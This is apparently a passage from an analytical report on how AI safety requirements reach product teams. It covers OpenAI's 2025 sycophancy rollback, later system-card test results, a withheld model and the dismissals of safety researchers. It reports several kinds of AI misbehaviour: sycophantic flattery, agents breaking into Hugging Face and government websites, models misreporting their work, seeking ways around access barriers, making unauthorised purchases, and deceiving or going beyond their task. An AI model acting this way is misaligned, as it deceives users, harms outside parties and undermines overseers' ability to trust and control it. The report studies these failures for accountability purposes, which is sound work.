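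The language of good design has persisted alongside the law. Zhukov's *Why "secure by design" is the new standard for open source*, which the software company Red Hat published in October 2026, recommends secure-by-design practices as a way to comply with the Act while reducing risks and costs. The post gives managers a quality framing and a constraint framing together, and a fine backs the constraint.

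### The comparison with car safety

Easterly likes to compare software with cars. For decades people blamed drivers for road deaths. In 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader blamed the design of the cars in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and manufacturers later added seat belts, airbags and better brakes. Easterly argues that software is still in its "before seat belts" era, with makers blaming customers for not installing updates.

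The comparison with car safety supports the idea that makers are better placed than users to prevent harm, but it is weaker support for a voluntary pledge. Easterly stresses public demand, but the US Congress passed a law in 1966 that let the government set binding safety standards for cars, and new cars had to have seat belts from 1968. Alrich, in *Secure by Design produced a great design, but not great security*, attributes the change to both public pressure and strong federal regulation.

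Carmakers had tried selling safety before the law required it. Ford advertised safety features in its 1956 cars, including optional seat belts, and Chevrolet outsold it that year. Many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. That was a poor inference, because Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before, when Ford ran no such campaign. But the episode gave managers who doubted the value of safety a story to repeat, and a safety team could face the same reaction if its appeal to quality coincides with weak sales.

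Car buyers can also compare the safety of different models, because the US government has published crash-test results since the late 1970s. Software has no equally simple test. The advisory committee noted that existing tools find individual flaws but miss many or most flaws of a given type, and it wanted research into measuring whether software follows good design practices. Hughes describes a planned US label for smart devices that would include instructions for setting them up securely, and notes the irony that Secure by Design wants devices that are secure without such instructions.

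Hughes also estimates that there are hundreds of thousands of software suppliers but fewer than 1,000 carmakers, of which 12 to 15 are major. Much of the code in commercial products comes from open-source projects, whose volunteers come and go, and Alrich asks who could sign a pledge on their behalf. Preventing flaws at the source can still work, since Google has nearly eliminated some types of flaw from its own code, and a safer version of a popular framework protects every product built on it. Alrich therefore goes too far in concluding that the industry should stop trying to prevent flaws at the source and concentrate on managing them, although managing them is still necessary for code that nobody has rebuilt.

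Software security also differs from car safety because attackers adapt. A seat belt stays effective because crashes don't change in response to it, but attackers who can no longer use one type of flaw look for another. Removing a whole type of flaw still closes that route permanently, which repairing a single flaw does not.

Making seat belts compulsory equipment did not get most Americans to wear them. In the early 1980s, more than a decade after the requirement, fewer than one in five Americans in cars wore them, and use rose sharply only after states began to require it. The pledge suggests that products remind people to turn on multi-factor authentication, and calls these reminders "seat belt chimes". As evidence for this goal, it accepts either a change in the product or a change in how many customers use the control. The change in use is much closer to the protection that customers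 actually get.

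## How safety requirements fare with product teams inside AI companies

CISA could only ask software makers to put security first. Inside an AI company, someone can hold back a release, and a safety team has to get its requirement to that person in a form that can influence the decision. Much of the public evidence on how this works concerns OpenAI. The company published a detailed account of a ChatGPT update it withdrew in 2025, and reporters later interviewed its staff about the decision. Its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, describe many of its tests.

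### How a requirement reaches an AI model

Developers can code a confirmation step directly into ordinary software, but an AI model learns most of its behaviour in training, so a company has to use less direct methods to stop it flattering people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes most of the steps involved.

The company starts with written rules, called the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025. To teach a model to follow these rules, developers take one that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal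 affects the result as much as the choice of signals.

The company then tests the finished model, and people review the results before launch. Separately, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires.

| Route | What it does | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Written behaviour rules | Describe how the model should act | Not unless somebody checks the model against them |
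| Training signals | Make some answers more likely than others | No |
| Tests | Measure how often the model misbehaves | Only if the company has made them blocking |
| Launch review | Weighs test results, testers' impressions and A/B tests | Yes |
| Severe-risk framework | Requires safeguards above a set level of capability | Yes, until the safeguards are in place |

In September 2026 the framework put conditions on a release without preventing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At that level the framework requires safeguards even for use inside the company. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company paused noncompliant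 internal work until it met the requirements, then released the model with stronger protections.

A framework of this kind covers only the risks it lists. On 15 April 2025, ten days before the sycophantic update reached all users, OpenAI published a new version of the framework that no longer included "mass manipulation", as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes. Flattery might not have met the old definition of mass manipulation, but after the change the framework gave nobody a reason to check.

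The GPT-6 Astra card also includes figures on the confirmation step that help compare written rules with training. OpenAI tested its models in simulated email, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and many opportunities to go wrong, and counted the tasks that ended in harm, such as an unauthorised purchase. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused harm in 18.8% of tasks. With a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, it caused harm in 8.0%, and its destructive actions fell from 2.9% to none. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions, caused harm in 3.4% of tasks without the policy and 3.0% with it. The newer model did better without the policy than the older one did with it, probably in part because of that training, although the two models differ in many other ways.

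### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In the year before the April update, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that changed its personality and helpfulness. Each one combined many small adjustments that developers had first tested separately. The April update changed how the model used feedback from users, its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

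OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the older signals score an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the user ratings have weight *w* and the older signals have weight 1 − *w*, training favours the honest answer when 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* is greater than 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*, which holds when *w* is below 2/7, or about 0.29. Suppose *w* starts at 0.10 and three changes each raise it by 0.08. Training still favours the honest answer after any one change, which brings *w* to 0.18, but it favours the flattering answer after all three, which bring *w* to 0.34.

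Before launch, the update generally did well in automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, such as someone asking for help with a crime. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but used these tests more to track progress than to block a launch. It had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

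Experienced model designers also talked to the new version in sessions that OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the update. The test recorded thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on users' thumbs ratings, a good score from users was close to what the training had aimed for and gave little information about side effects.

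OpenAI then chose to rely on its figures over its testers' impressions. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later described the launch as "the wrong call".

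OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within days of each other, and they proposed different kinds of remedy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which treats the fault as a poor measure of quality. In the second, published on 2 May, OpenAI went further and promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could measure them only roughly and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, ask some volunteers to try updates early and explain the known limitations of each update.

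### What staff told reporters

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation published about seven months after the update, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI released a version known inside the company as HH. Four employees said users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the product team.

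The testers' objection seems to have been more definite than OpenAI's account implied. The company wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy informally but did not name it in the launch review, and the warning therefore did not reach the people who decided.

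OpenAI also weighed sycophancy against other qualities when it rolled back the update for being too flattering. It returned to a March version called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering. The company did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding.

Anthropic, a competitor, had already built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Sycophancy is also difficult to remove late in development. Experts warned in Fortune (2025) that a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. A product team that discovers the problem a week before launch may have to choose between a long delay and releasing a sycophantic model, so a test is much more useful if it runs on each training change and on all the changes combined.

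### How far one case can go

The update is good evidence that writing a requirement down is not enough. In the password experiments, many developers left out security because nobody had asked for it. OpenAI, however, had asked in a public document for models that do not flatter. The update still went out because no launch test measured flattery, and flattery raised scores on the existing measures.

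The case is weaker evidence that a launch-blocking rule would have stopped the update. Somebody would still have had to decide whether "slightly off" amounted to a behaviour problem, and the A/B test gave them a reason to decide it didn't. A blocking rule is easier to apply with a test and a pass mark, and OpenAI had neither for sycophancy.

The public knows about this launch because it failed. Testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and may have stopped others that nobody outside the company has heard of. If they had doubts about ten updates and one went wrong, a rule that blocked launches on doubts alone would have delayed nine harmless ones. OpenAI would need to compare testers' impressions with later results across all its updates to know how much weight such doubts deserve.

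Later improvements cannot show which part of the reform worked either, because OpenAI changed the category of the requirement, the tests and the approval process at the same time. Its reputation had also suffered, and by late 2025 five wrongful-death lawsuits had followed.

### Behaviour tests since the rollback

OpenAI has published more tests of this kind since 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health, and reported that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. But a worse score on such a benchmark has not always stopped a release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 noted that GPT-5.1, which was already in use, had scored lower on suicide and self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

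OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) shows how the company handled mixed results for a ChatGPT model in May 2026. The table gives the share of difficult test conversations in which each model gave no disallowed answer.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 86.7% | 70.3% | Yes |
| Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% | Yes |
| Hate | 90.4% | 82.7% | No |
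| Extremism | 100% | 94.3% | No |

OpenAI released the model with an extra filter for sexual content and stricter settings for users it believes are under 18. The model also scored lower on emotional reliance, but not significantly. The company therefore checked conversations from online experiments, saw no increase in poor responses, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. This was better than the April 2025 procedure, because OpenAI used the online data to look for harmful answers instead of to measure whether users were pleased.

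However, OpenAI's use of statistical significance means that a small test can miss a large decline. The score for hate fell by more than the score for sexual content, yet only the fall for sexual content was significant, probably because OpenAI had fewer test conversations about hate. Suppose the old model behaves well in 90 of 100 conversations and the new one in 82 of another 100. The 95% confidence interval for the decline runs from about −2 percentage points (a slight improvement) to about 18, so the decline is not significant. With 1,000 conversations for each model and the same percentages, the interval would run from 5 to 11.

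A company that blocks a launch only when tests show that a model is worse gives its product team a reason to run small tests. If the company instead requires evidence that any decline is smaller than, say, three points, a small test will delay the launch, and the product team will want a larger one. A company could call either rule "launch-blocking". The published results for hate and extremism are compatible with a serious decline, so a safety team that wanted a hard limit would have to insist on the second, stricter rule.

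By September 2026, some alignment tests could block a model's use. Before OpenAI's staff could use GPT-6 Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass what the company calls "blocking alignment evaluations", and a period of restricted use followed. OpenAI introduced these evaluations after an incident in July in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The published results include tests of deception, which in 2025 had mostly been used to track progress. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work in coding tasks about four times as often as Astra, and when its search tool was broken, it failed to admit this about ten times as often. Astra also scored better on emotional reliance. No heading in the first nine sections of Astra's system card mentions sycophancy, although the tests of mental health and emotional reliance cover some of the same harm, and OpenAI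 may run tests that it does not publish.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more prone than earlier models to deception and to going beyond its task. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

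| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against release | Testers' impressions | Poor scores on alignment tests |
| Evidence for release | Good automated tests and a positive A/B test | More persistence in finishing tasks |
| Circumstances | OpenAI expected the update to be subtle | Agents had exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were about to meet the US president |
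| Decision | Release, then withdrawal within days | No release |

OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with its promise of May 2025, since concern about how a model behaves outweighed the reasons to ship it. But other circumstances had also changed. A test score is harder to dismiss than an impression. The company had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. It had also released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before, so customers already had a new model. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have made the same decision with a weaker product on sale and no public pressure.

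Jackson thinks the company deserves credit for the decision but objects that a private company should not make it. A company can lower a bar it sets for itself. Georgetown Law complained in 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed the internal benchmarks it uses to decide when to release a model, and the public cannot work out what the bar is from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar".

### Whether alignment is product quality

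Many people in the industry argue that alignment needs no separate justification because it makes a better product. The best-known evidence is an OpenAI paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, on human demonstrations and ratings so that it would do what people asked. Raters preferred the trained model's answers to the original's about 85% of the time. They even preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) to the original with 175 billion, which suggests that alignment training improved the model more for users than a hundredfold increase in size.

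The raters in that study were contractors who judged answers to prompts that mostly came from OpenAI's customers, so the answers did not affect them. The study also measured how well models follow instructions, which overlaps only partly with safety. The trained model was more truthful than the original. It was less toxic when told to be respectful, but more toxic when told to be toxic. A model that does whatever its user wants is a better product for that user, but it is also more useful to people with bad intentions.

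The commercial argument for safety has grown stronger as people have begun to give whole tasks to AI agents. Someone who gives an agent access to their files needs to know that it will stay within its instructions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it told customers that this was its most aligned model and that they could delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presents alignment to buyers alongside professional work, factuality and coding. If customers choose models partly for this reason, the product team has its own motive to stop agents from deleting files without approval.

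The argument depends on users noticing the fault and suffering from it themselves, which is true of some behaviours and not of others.

| Behaviour | What the user sees at the time | Who suffers | Do users' ratings discourage it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an instruction | A wrong result | The user | Usually |
| Inventing a fact | A confident answer | The user, perhaps much later | Only if the user checks |
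| Flattery | An agreeable answer | The user, perhaps much later | No, they may reward it |
| Breaking into another system to finish a task | A finished task | Somebody else | No, they may reward it |

The strongest evidence against relying on users' preferences comes from ChatGPT. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use it daily for a month and found that those who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, so this does not prove that heavy use harms people, but a product team cannot treat a rise in use as a rise in well-being. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 560,000 and 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. An A/B test with a few thousand users would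 include only a handful of them.

OpenAI came under commercial pressure again soon after it made ChatGPT safer. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered people less and pushed back against delusions. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company also let customers choose a friendlier personality.

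Return rates do not distinguish people who come back to a chatbot because it solved their problem from people who come back because it agrees with them. Anthropic's researchers found a similar weakness in 2023 in models built to predict human preferences, which often favoured a well-written answer that confirmed a misconception over an accurate one. OpenAI says in its defence that it seeks "healthy engagement" and that people come back because they find the chatbot useful. That is often true, and any well-run company would pay attention to whether people return to its product.

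Agents may also harm people who are not customers. OpenAI tested how its models react to a barrier, such as a message that denies them access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Some customers would probably call the older model more capable, since it gives up less easily. GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence raised the same conflict between what customers value and respect for barriers. If a product team treats respect for barriers as one quality among several, a popular enough improvement in persistence can outweigh it. Only treating it as a limit rules that out. Outsiders also have the least claim on a product team's attention, and safety training tends to work less well when it is meant to protect them.

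### Studies of the people who do the work

Few researchers have been able to watch launch decisions at AI companies, but several have interviewed the people who try to influence them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics in technology companies. The paper calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because, like founders, they have to win support for a new kind of work. They described three main barriers: their companies organised work around product launches, rewarded what they could measure, and reorganised teams so often that ethics staff lost the colleagues who had learned to trust them. Raising a problem was also a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

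The ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had also struggled with metrics and launch dates. Reorganisation matters for framing because a safety team that persuades a product manager has won over only one person. When that manager moves to another team, an informal agreement to include the confirmation step may lapse, while a blocking test stays in the launch process.

In *Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 300 people in similar roles about their use of generative AI. Most were uncertain what responsible use meant, had no clear incentive to pursue it, and assumed that other teams were handling the ethical questions. Some still found small things to do without asking permission, such as adding a check on an AI system's output or handling data more strictly. These steps take little effort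 and carry little risk, but a manager cannot use them to delay a launch.

Privacy is a useful comparison because the law already treats it as a limit. For *"I Don't Know If We're Doing Good. I Don't Know If We're Doing Bad"*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who develop consumer AI products. Regulations and company policies defined their privacy work, and most had little motivation to go beyond the minimum. Few knew about the privacy risks that AI itself creates, and their usual tools did not help with those risks. The law had made privacy part of everyone's job, but it had also fixed what that job covered, so new risks went unnoticed. Similarly, if a company turned sycophancy into one blocking test, product teams could pass it without anyone looking for other ways a chatbot might exploit its users.

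All three studies rely on what people chose to tell researchers. Ethics staff may blame managers for failures that had other causes, and product managers may exaggerate their own good deeds. None of the studies measured whether the products became safer, and none compared a quality framing with a constraint framing.

### Everyone's job or a team with a veto

Several companies have decided to put safety work inside the teams that build products. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, and said it would integrate the team's members more deeply into its other research. Meta moved most of its responsible-AI team into its generative AI group in 2023. That year Microsoft closed an ethics and society team that had helped designers apply its AI principles. Microsoft said more people in its product teams were now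 accountable for those principles, and it kept a central Office of Responsible AI to write the rules.

The companies have a reasonable argument for having safety specialists work alongside engineers. Specialists who arrive at the end find problems when repairs are most expensive, and they know less about the product than the people who built it. Embedded specialists can change the reward signals before training starts, while a reviewer can only accept or reject the result. Google's experience with secure frameworks also suggests that a control works best when it is built into the tools engineers ordinarily use.

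Former staff have argued that integration removes the only people whose job is to object. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and said his team had struggled to get enough computing power. According to Georgetown Law, nearly half of OpenAI's researchers on the safety of highly capable AI reportedly left in the following months. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested an early model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave detailed, disturbing guidance. She told the *New York Times* that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

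The study by Smith and colleagues partly supports the critics, since many product managers thought somebody else was handling responsibility. When safety is everyone's job, each person can reasonably assume that a colleague has done it. But a separate team solves this only if its objection can affect the decision, and Model Behavior, a specialist team, saw the problem in April 2025 but lost the argument.

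A veto also works only on decisions that reach the people who hold it. Since September 2024, OpenAI's board has had a safety committee that can delay releases. The company does not mention the committee in its account of the sycophantic update, which it had expected to be minor and did not announce in advance. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had approved the launch. OpenAI has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", but a senior committee cannot examine every adjustment to a model that changes every few weeks. Someone more junior has to decide which updates the committee sees, and that person may be on the product team.

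The two models can work together, because building a control and deciding whether a product may ship without it are separate jobs. A product team can own the confirmation step while someone outside the team decides whether it works well enough. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy moved in this direction for severe risks by requiring the chief executive and a named safety officer to decide together whether a model's safeguards were adequate. But both work for the company that profits from the launch, which is why Jackson and others want someone outside it to decide.

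### The dismissals of October 2026

Specialists who can block a launch still depend on the company for their jobs. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". An Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides' accounts.

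OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three employees it dismissed had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It gave few details, but insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

Three researchers dismissed by OpenAI published a letter to its safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing Korbak was the way Korbak communicated with METR, the independent non-profit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job, and said OpenAI had provided no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI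 dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company may have to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even if they work on safety, and it may be unable to publish the details. It could also use a rule about secrets to remove people whose findings are inconvenient. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers had raised, but this timing does not settle the question either.

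Whatever the investigation found, colleagues will draw their own conclusions. The three researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely and disagreeing openly about safety. If that is true, the company may hear about fewer problems in its next models, and its launch reviews would look cleaner as a result. This possibility is worth taking seriously because nurses in the hospital study reported more errors where they felt safe to speak up, but nobody has published a measurement of what OpenAI's staff now report. The researchers asked the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it. Staff could then report problems to someone who does not answer to the product team.

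## Working methods for safety teams that need product teams to act

Most safety teams cannot hold back a release, so they have to persuade a product manager to spend developers' time on a control, and then persuade the next manager to keep it. Researchers have tested workshops for this purpose and studied which arguments work when employees raise an issue with their managers. The evidence is weaker than that from the password experiments because hardly any of these studies had a control group.

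### Workshops in which developers make the case

Weir's doctoral thesis, *Using Workshops to Improve Security in Software Development Teams* (2020), reports trials of the workshops with 19 development teams in 11 organisations. The workshops begin with a game in which developers play product managers, choosing security improvements on a limited budget and then learning which attacks got through. Hardly anyone can stop every attack, so players see that security means choosing between risks. The developers then brainstorm threats to their own product and judge how likely and damaging each one is. Facilitators avoided phrases such as "you must" because Weir wanted developers to drive the changes themselves.

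The first round ran at three organisations and took between 24 and 67 hours of staff time at each. Weir interviewed team members before the workshops and about three months later, and went back to two of the organisations after a year. One of them, a software company with about 50 staff, had added an automatic check for known flaws in outside components to its build process, and the check was still running. Its developers had also begun reviewing one common type of flaw at a time, and playing a game in which one of them secretly planted flaws for reviewers to find, but they had stopped doing both. The reviews had found more work than the schedule allowed, and the game had ended after someone mistook a colleague's honest error for sabotage.

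A tiny non-profit abandoned a plan to store personal data on its website and was still assessing threats at the start of projects a year later. Nothing measurable changed at a multinational whose developers already knew a lot about security. The software company kept the practices it had built into its pipeline but dropped those that depended on spare time. This fits research on safe defaults, but it is only one company.

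For the second round, the researchers added a workshop on persuasion because they had noticed that product managers find it hard to compare a new feature with a warning that something terrible might happen (Weir, Becker and Blair, 2022, *Incorporating software security*). They had 88 developers at eight organisations work out how fixing each threat would benefit the organisation. In effect, the developers wrote their own quality framing. They came up with 50 selling points, and only two were about avoiding a disaster.

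The researchers rated how far each group involved product managers or clients in security decisions, on a five-step scale from no mention in interviews to established practice.

| Group | What changed | Improvement in rating |
|---|---|---|
| University team building prototypes | Added a security section to the document it hands to clients | Large |
| Government software team | Still built every security feature, but agreed the order with clients | Large |
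| Small mapping firm | Listed improvements and built them when new clients required them | Large |
| Firm running systems for commodity traders | Raised security with new clients | Large |
| Web developer | Offered security in gold, silver and bronze packages | Some |
| Maker of developer tools | Wrote sales pitches for four improvements | Some |
| Maker of connected devices | Recognised security as an advantage over cheaper rivals | None |
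| Retail web company | Devised improvements for teams elsewhere in the company | None |

The ratings are probably too favourable. The interviewers did not ask directly about each practice, so a practice that nobody mentioned counted as absent. By the final interviews, about three months after the start, people had attended workshops and follow-up sessions on the practices and so were probably more likely to mention them. Two researchers coded the interviews, and the higher of their ratings counted. In the thesis, Weir also raised any later rating that had fallen back to its earlier level, reasoning that people had just not mentioned the practice again. This happened in only a handful of cases, but it meant that the scale could not show a decline. Weir and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the persuasion workshop caused the improvements. The concrete changes in the table are better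 evidence than the ratings, because a colleague could check whether the new document exists.

Who led the workshops may have affected the results. Groups led by line managers improved by three steps on average, compared with two for those led by security specialists and half a step for those led by developers. This is only a hint, because there were just eight groups and the specialists worked with teams that were already skilled. The specialists also tended to dominate the discussion, and in one session people who had no chance to speak answered their email. Having a product manager in the room made little difference.

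Other things besides quality framing also helped. The researchers collected 26 statements about what had encouraged product managers and others to engage with security. Five were about customers who valued security once somebody explained it, five about outside rules such as payment-card audits, and five about politely insisting on a measure as a matter of principle. Only four were about working out together what a measure was worth.

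### Support around the request

Developers may not act on a good argument if they lack the time or skill. For *DASP* (2022), Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues interviewed 19 engineers and nine security specialists from 25 companies about why developers adopt security practices. They used a psychological model in which people act only if they have the capability, opportunity and motivation. The interviews produced 33 "drivers" of adoption in seven categories. Only four drivers are about understanding risks and benefits, the category where a safety team's reasons would have most of their effect. The other drivers concern matters such as training, tools, spare time and relations between teams.

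| Driver | Practitioners who mentioned it, of 28 |
|---|---|
| The company promotes or mandates security | 27 |
| Security takes less effort to learn or apply | 27 |
| Developers know the benefits | 24 |
| Engineering and security teams work together | 20 |
| Developers fear the consequences of not acting | 19 |
| Someone fills a dedicated security role | 18 |
| Checklists, dashboards or other reminders are available | 18 |

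These counts do not rank the drivers by strength. The interviewers asked about some topics directly, which made those more likely to come up, and most of the engineers were contacts of the researchers. The table also combines promoting and mandating security into one driver, so it cannot show which works better. Still, the table suggests that a safety team should offer to build part of the confirmation step, or supply a ready-made one, before it rewrites its memo.

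Many companies appoint security champions, who are product team members with a special interest in security, usually not experts, who answer colleagues' questions. Weir surveyed 335 Android developers and compared their answers with automated scans of their apps. Teams with champions or specialists used more security practices, but their apps had no fewer detectable flaws and had more encryption errors. Weir suggests that these teams make more errors because they use encryption more often, while a scanner cannot detect when an app should have used encryption but didn't. This explanation is plausible but untested. Apps that handle sensitive data are also more likely to have a champion, so the survey cannot show what effect champions have.

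The evidence on embedded safety staff consists mostly of individual accounts. At the multinational in Weir's first round, security specialists had to sign off finished work but gave developers little help, and the two sides were often in conflict. A tester who left for another company described a better arrangement there, in which a security specialist joined the planning and the security team then had a week to test each release. Weir, Rashid and Noble (2020) interviewed 12 experts in app security and 16 people who advise developers for *Challenging Software Developers*. They concluded that developers write more secure software when others keep questioning their decisions, and that specialists can influence those decisions but not control them. The interviewers asked only about what had worked, so they would not have heard how often the same methods failed. The paper's review of earlier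 research includes a failure, in which a consultant showed a large project its security problems but offered few solutions.

Checklists may help people who already agree with a requirement. Psychologists use the term goal neglect for ignoring a requirement that one understands and remembers. According to *The Case for Adaptive Security Interventions* (2020), this is more likely when the behaviour is new, when several requirements compete, or when nothing in the surroundings prompts the person. A line on a form can be such a prompt, and the non-profit in Weir's study added security to its code-review form. But there is little evidence that checklists work. After a first-round participant asked for a list to take away, Weir added one to the second round, but reports that the teams' use of checklists did not change. Reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues did no better with a checklist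 than with a simple request to look for security problems. Hale and Borys sensibly advise writing rules with the people who must follow them, but none of these studies compared a checklist designed that way with an ordinary one.

### Business arguments and moral arguments

Safety specialists without authority are in the same position as any employee who wants managers to act on something outside the plan. *The money or the morals* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) examines how employees win support for social issues such as protecting the environment. It concludes that moral arguments work better than financial ones, especially when they appeal to the company's own values or mission, although employees commonly believe they should talk about money. The American Psychological Association's press release, *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019),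 describes the four studies.

| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 141 working adults | Recalled raising a social issue with managers | Moral arguments tied to company values succeeded most |
| 88 pairs of employees and managers | Employees described their argument; managers rated how persuasive it was and how the company responded | The same |
| 170 adults | Imagined being supervisors and read business and moral arguments for a green technology | The business argument did better |
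| 305 pairs of employees and managers | Recalled one case; managers reported the resources they gave and whether refusing would have made them feel guilty | Moral arguments worked better when tied to company values |

In the only study where researchers controlled what people read, the business argument did better. Mayer suggests participants answered according to how they thought managers should decide. The paper's abstract still presents the experiment as support, which would make sense if appealing to the company's values also strengthened the moral argument in the experiment.

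The three surveys have a different weakness. Employees chose their own issues and arguments, and a company that already cares about the environment is more likely to act on an environmental proposal, whatever the employee says. It also gives the employee more values to cite. The differences in effectiveness may also have been modest. Mayer's (2016) slides for an early presentation of the research chart employees' effectiveness on an axis from 5 to 6, so the gaps shown are at most one point.

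The last survey also suggests why the moral argument might work. Managers seemed to respond because they expected to feel guilty if they refused, not because the argument inspired them. That is closer to a constraint framing than to a quality framing. A safety team could say, "We tell customers that they stay in control of their files, and this feature breaks that promise." In a Rice Business article, the management scholar Scott Sonenshein, one of the paper's authors, similarly advises people to listen to what a company says about its values and echo it. Mayer warns that moral language with no such link may backfire by making the issue look irrelevant to the company. Product safety has an advantage over most social issues because the product is already the company's business.

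### Five questions about a requirement

A safety team can use five questions to decide whether to present a requirement as a quality goal, a limit or both. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole, and the support for its parts varies.

| Question | What the answer affects | Basis |
|---|---|---|
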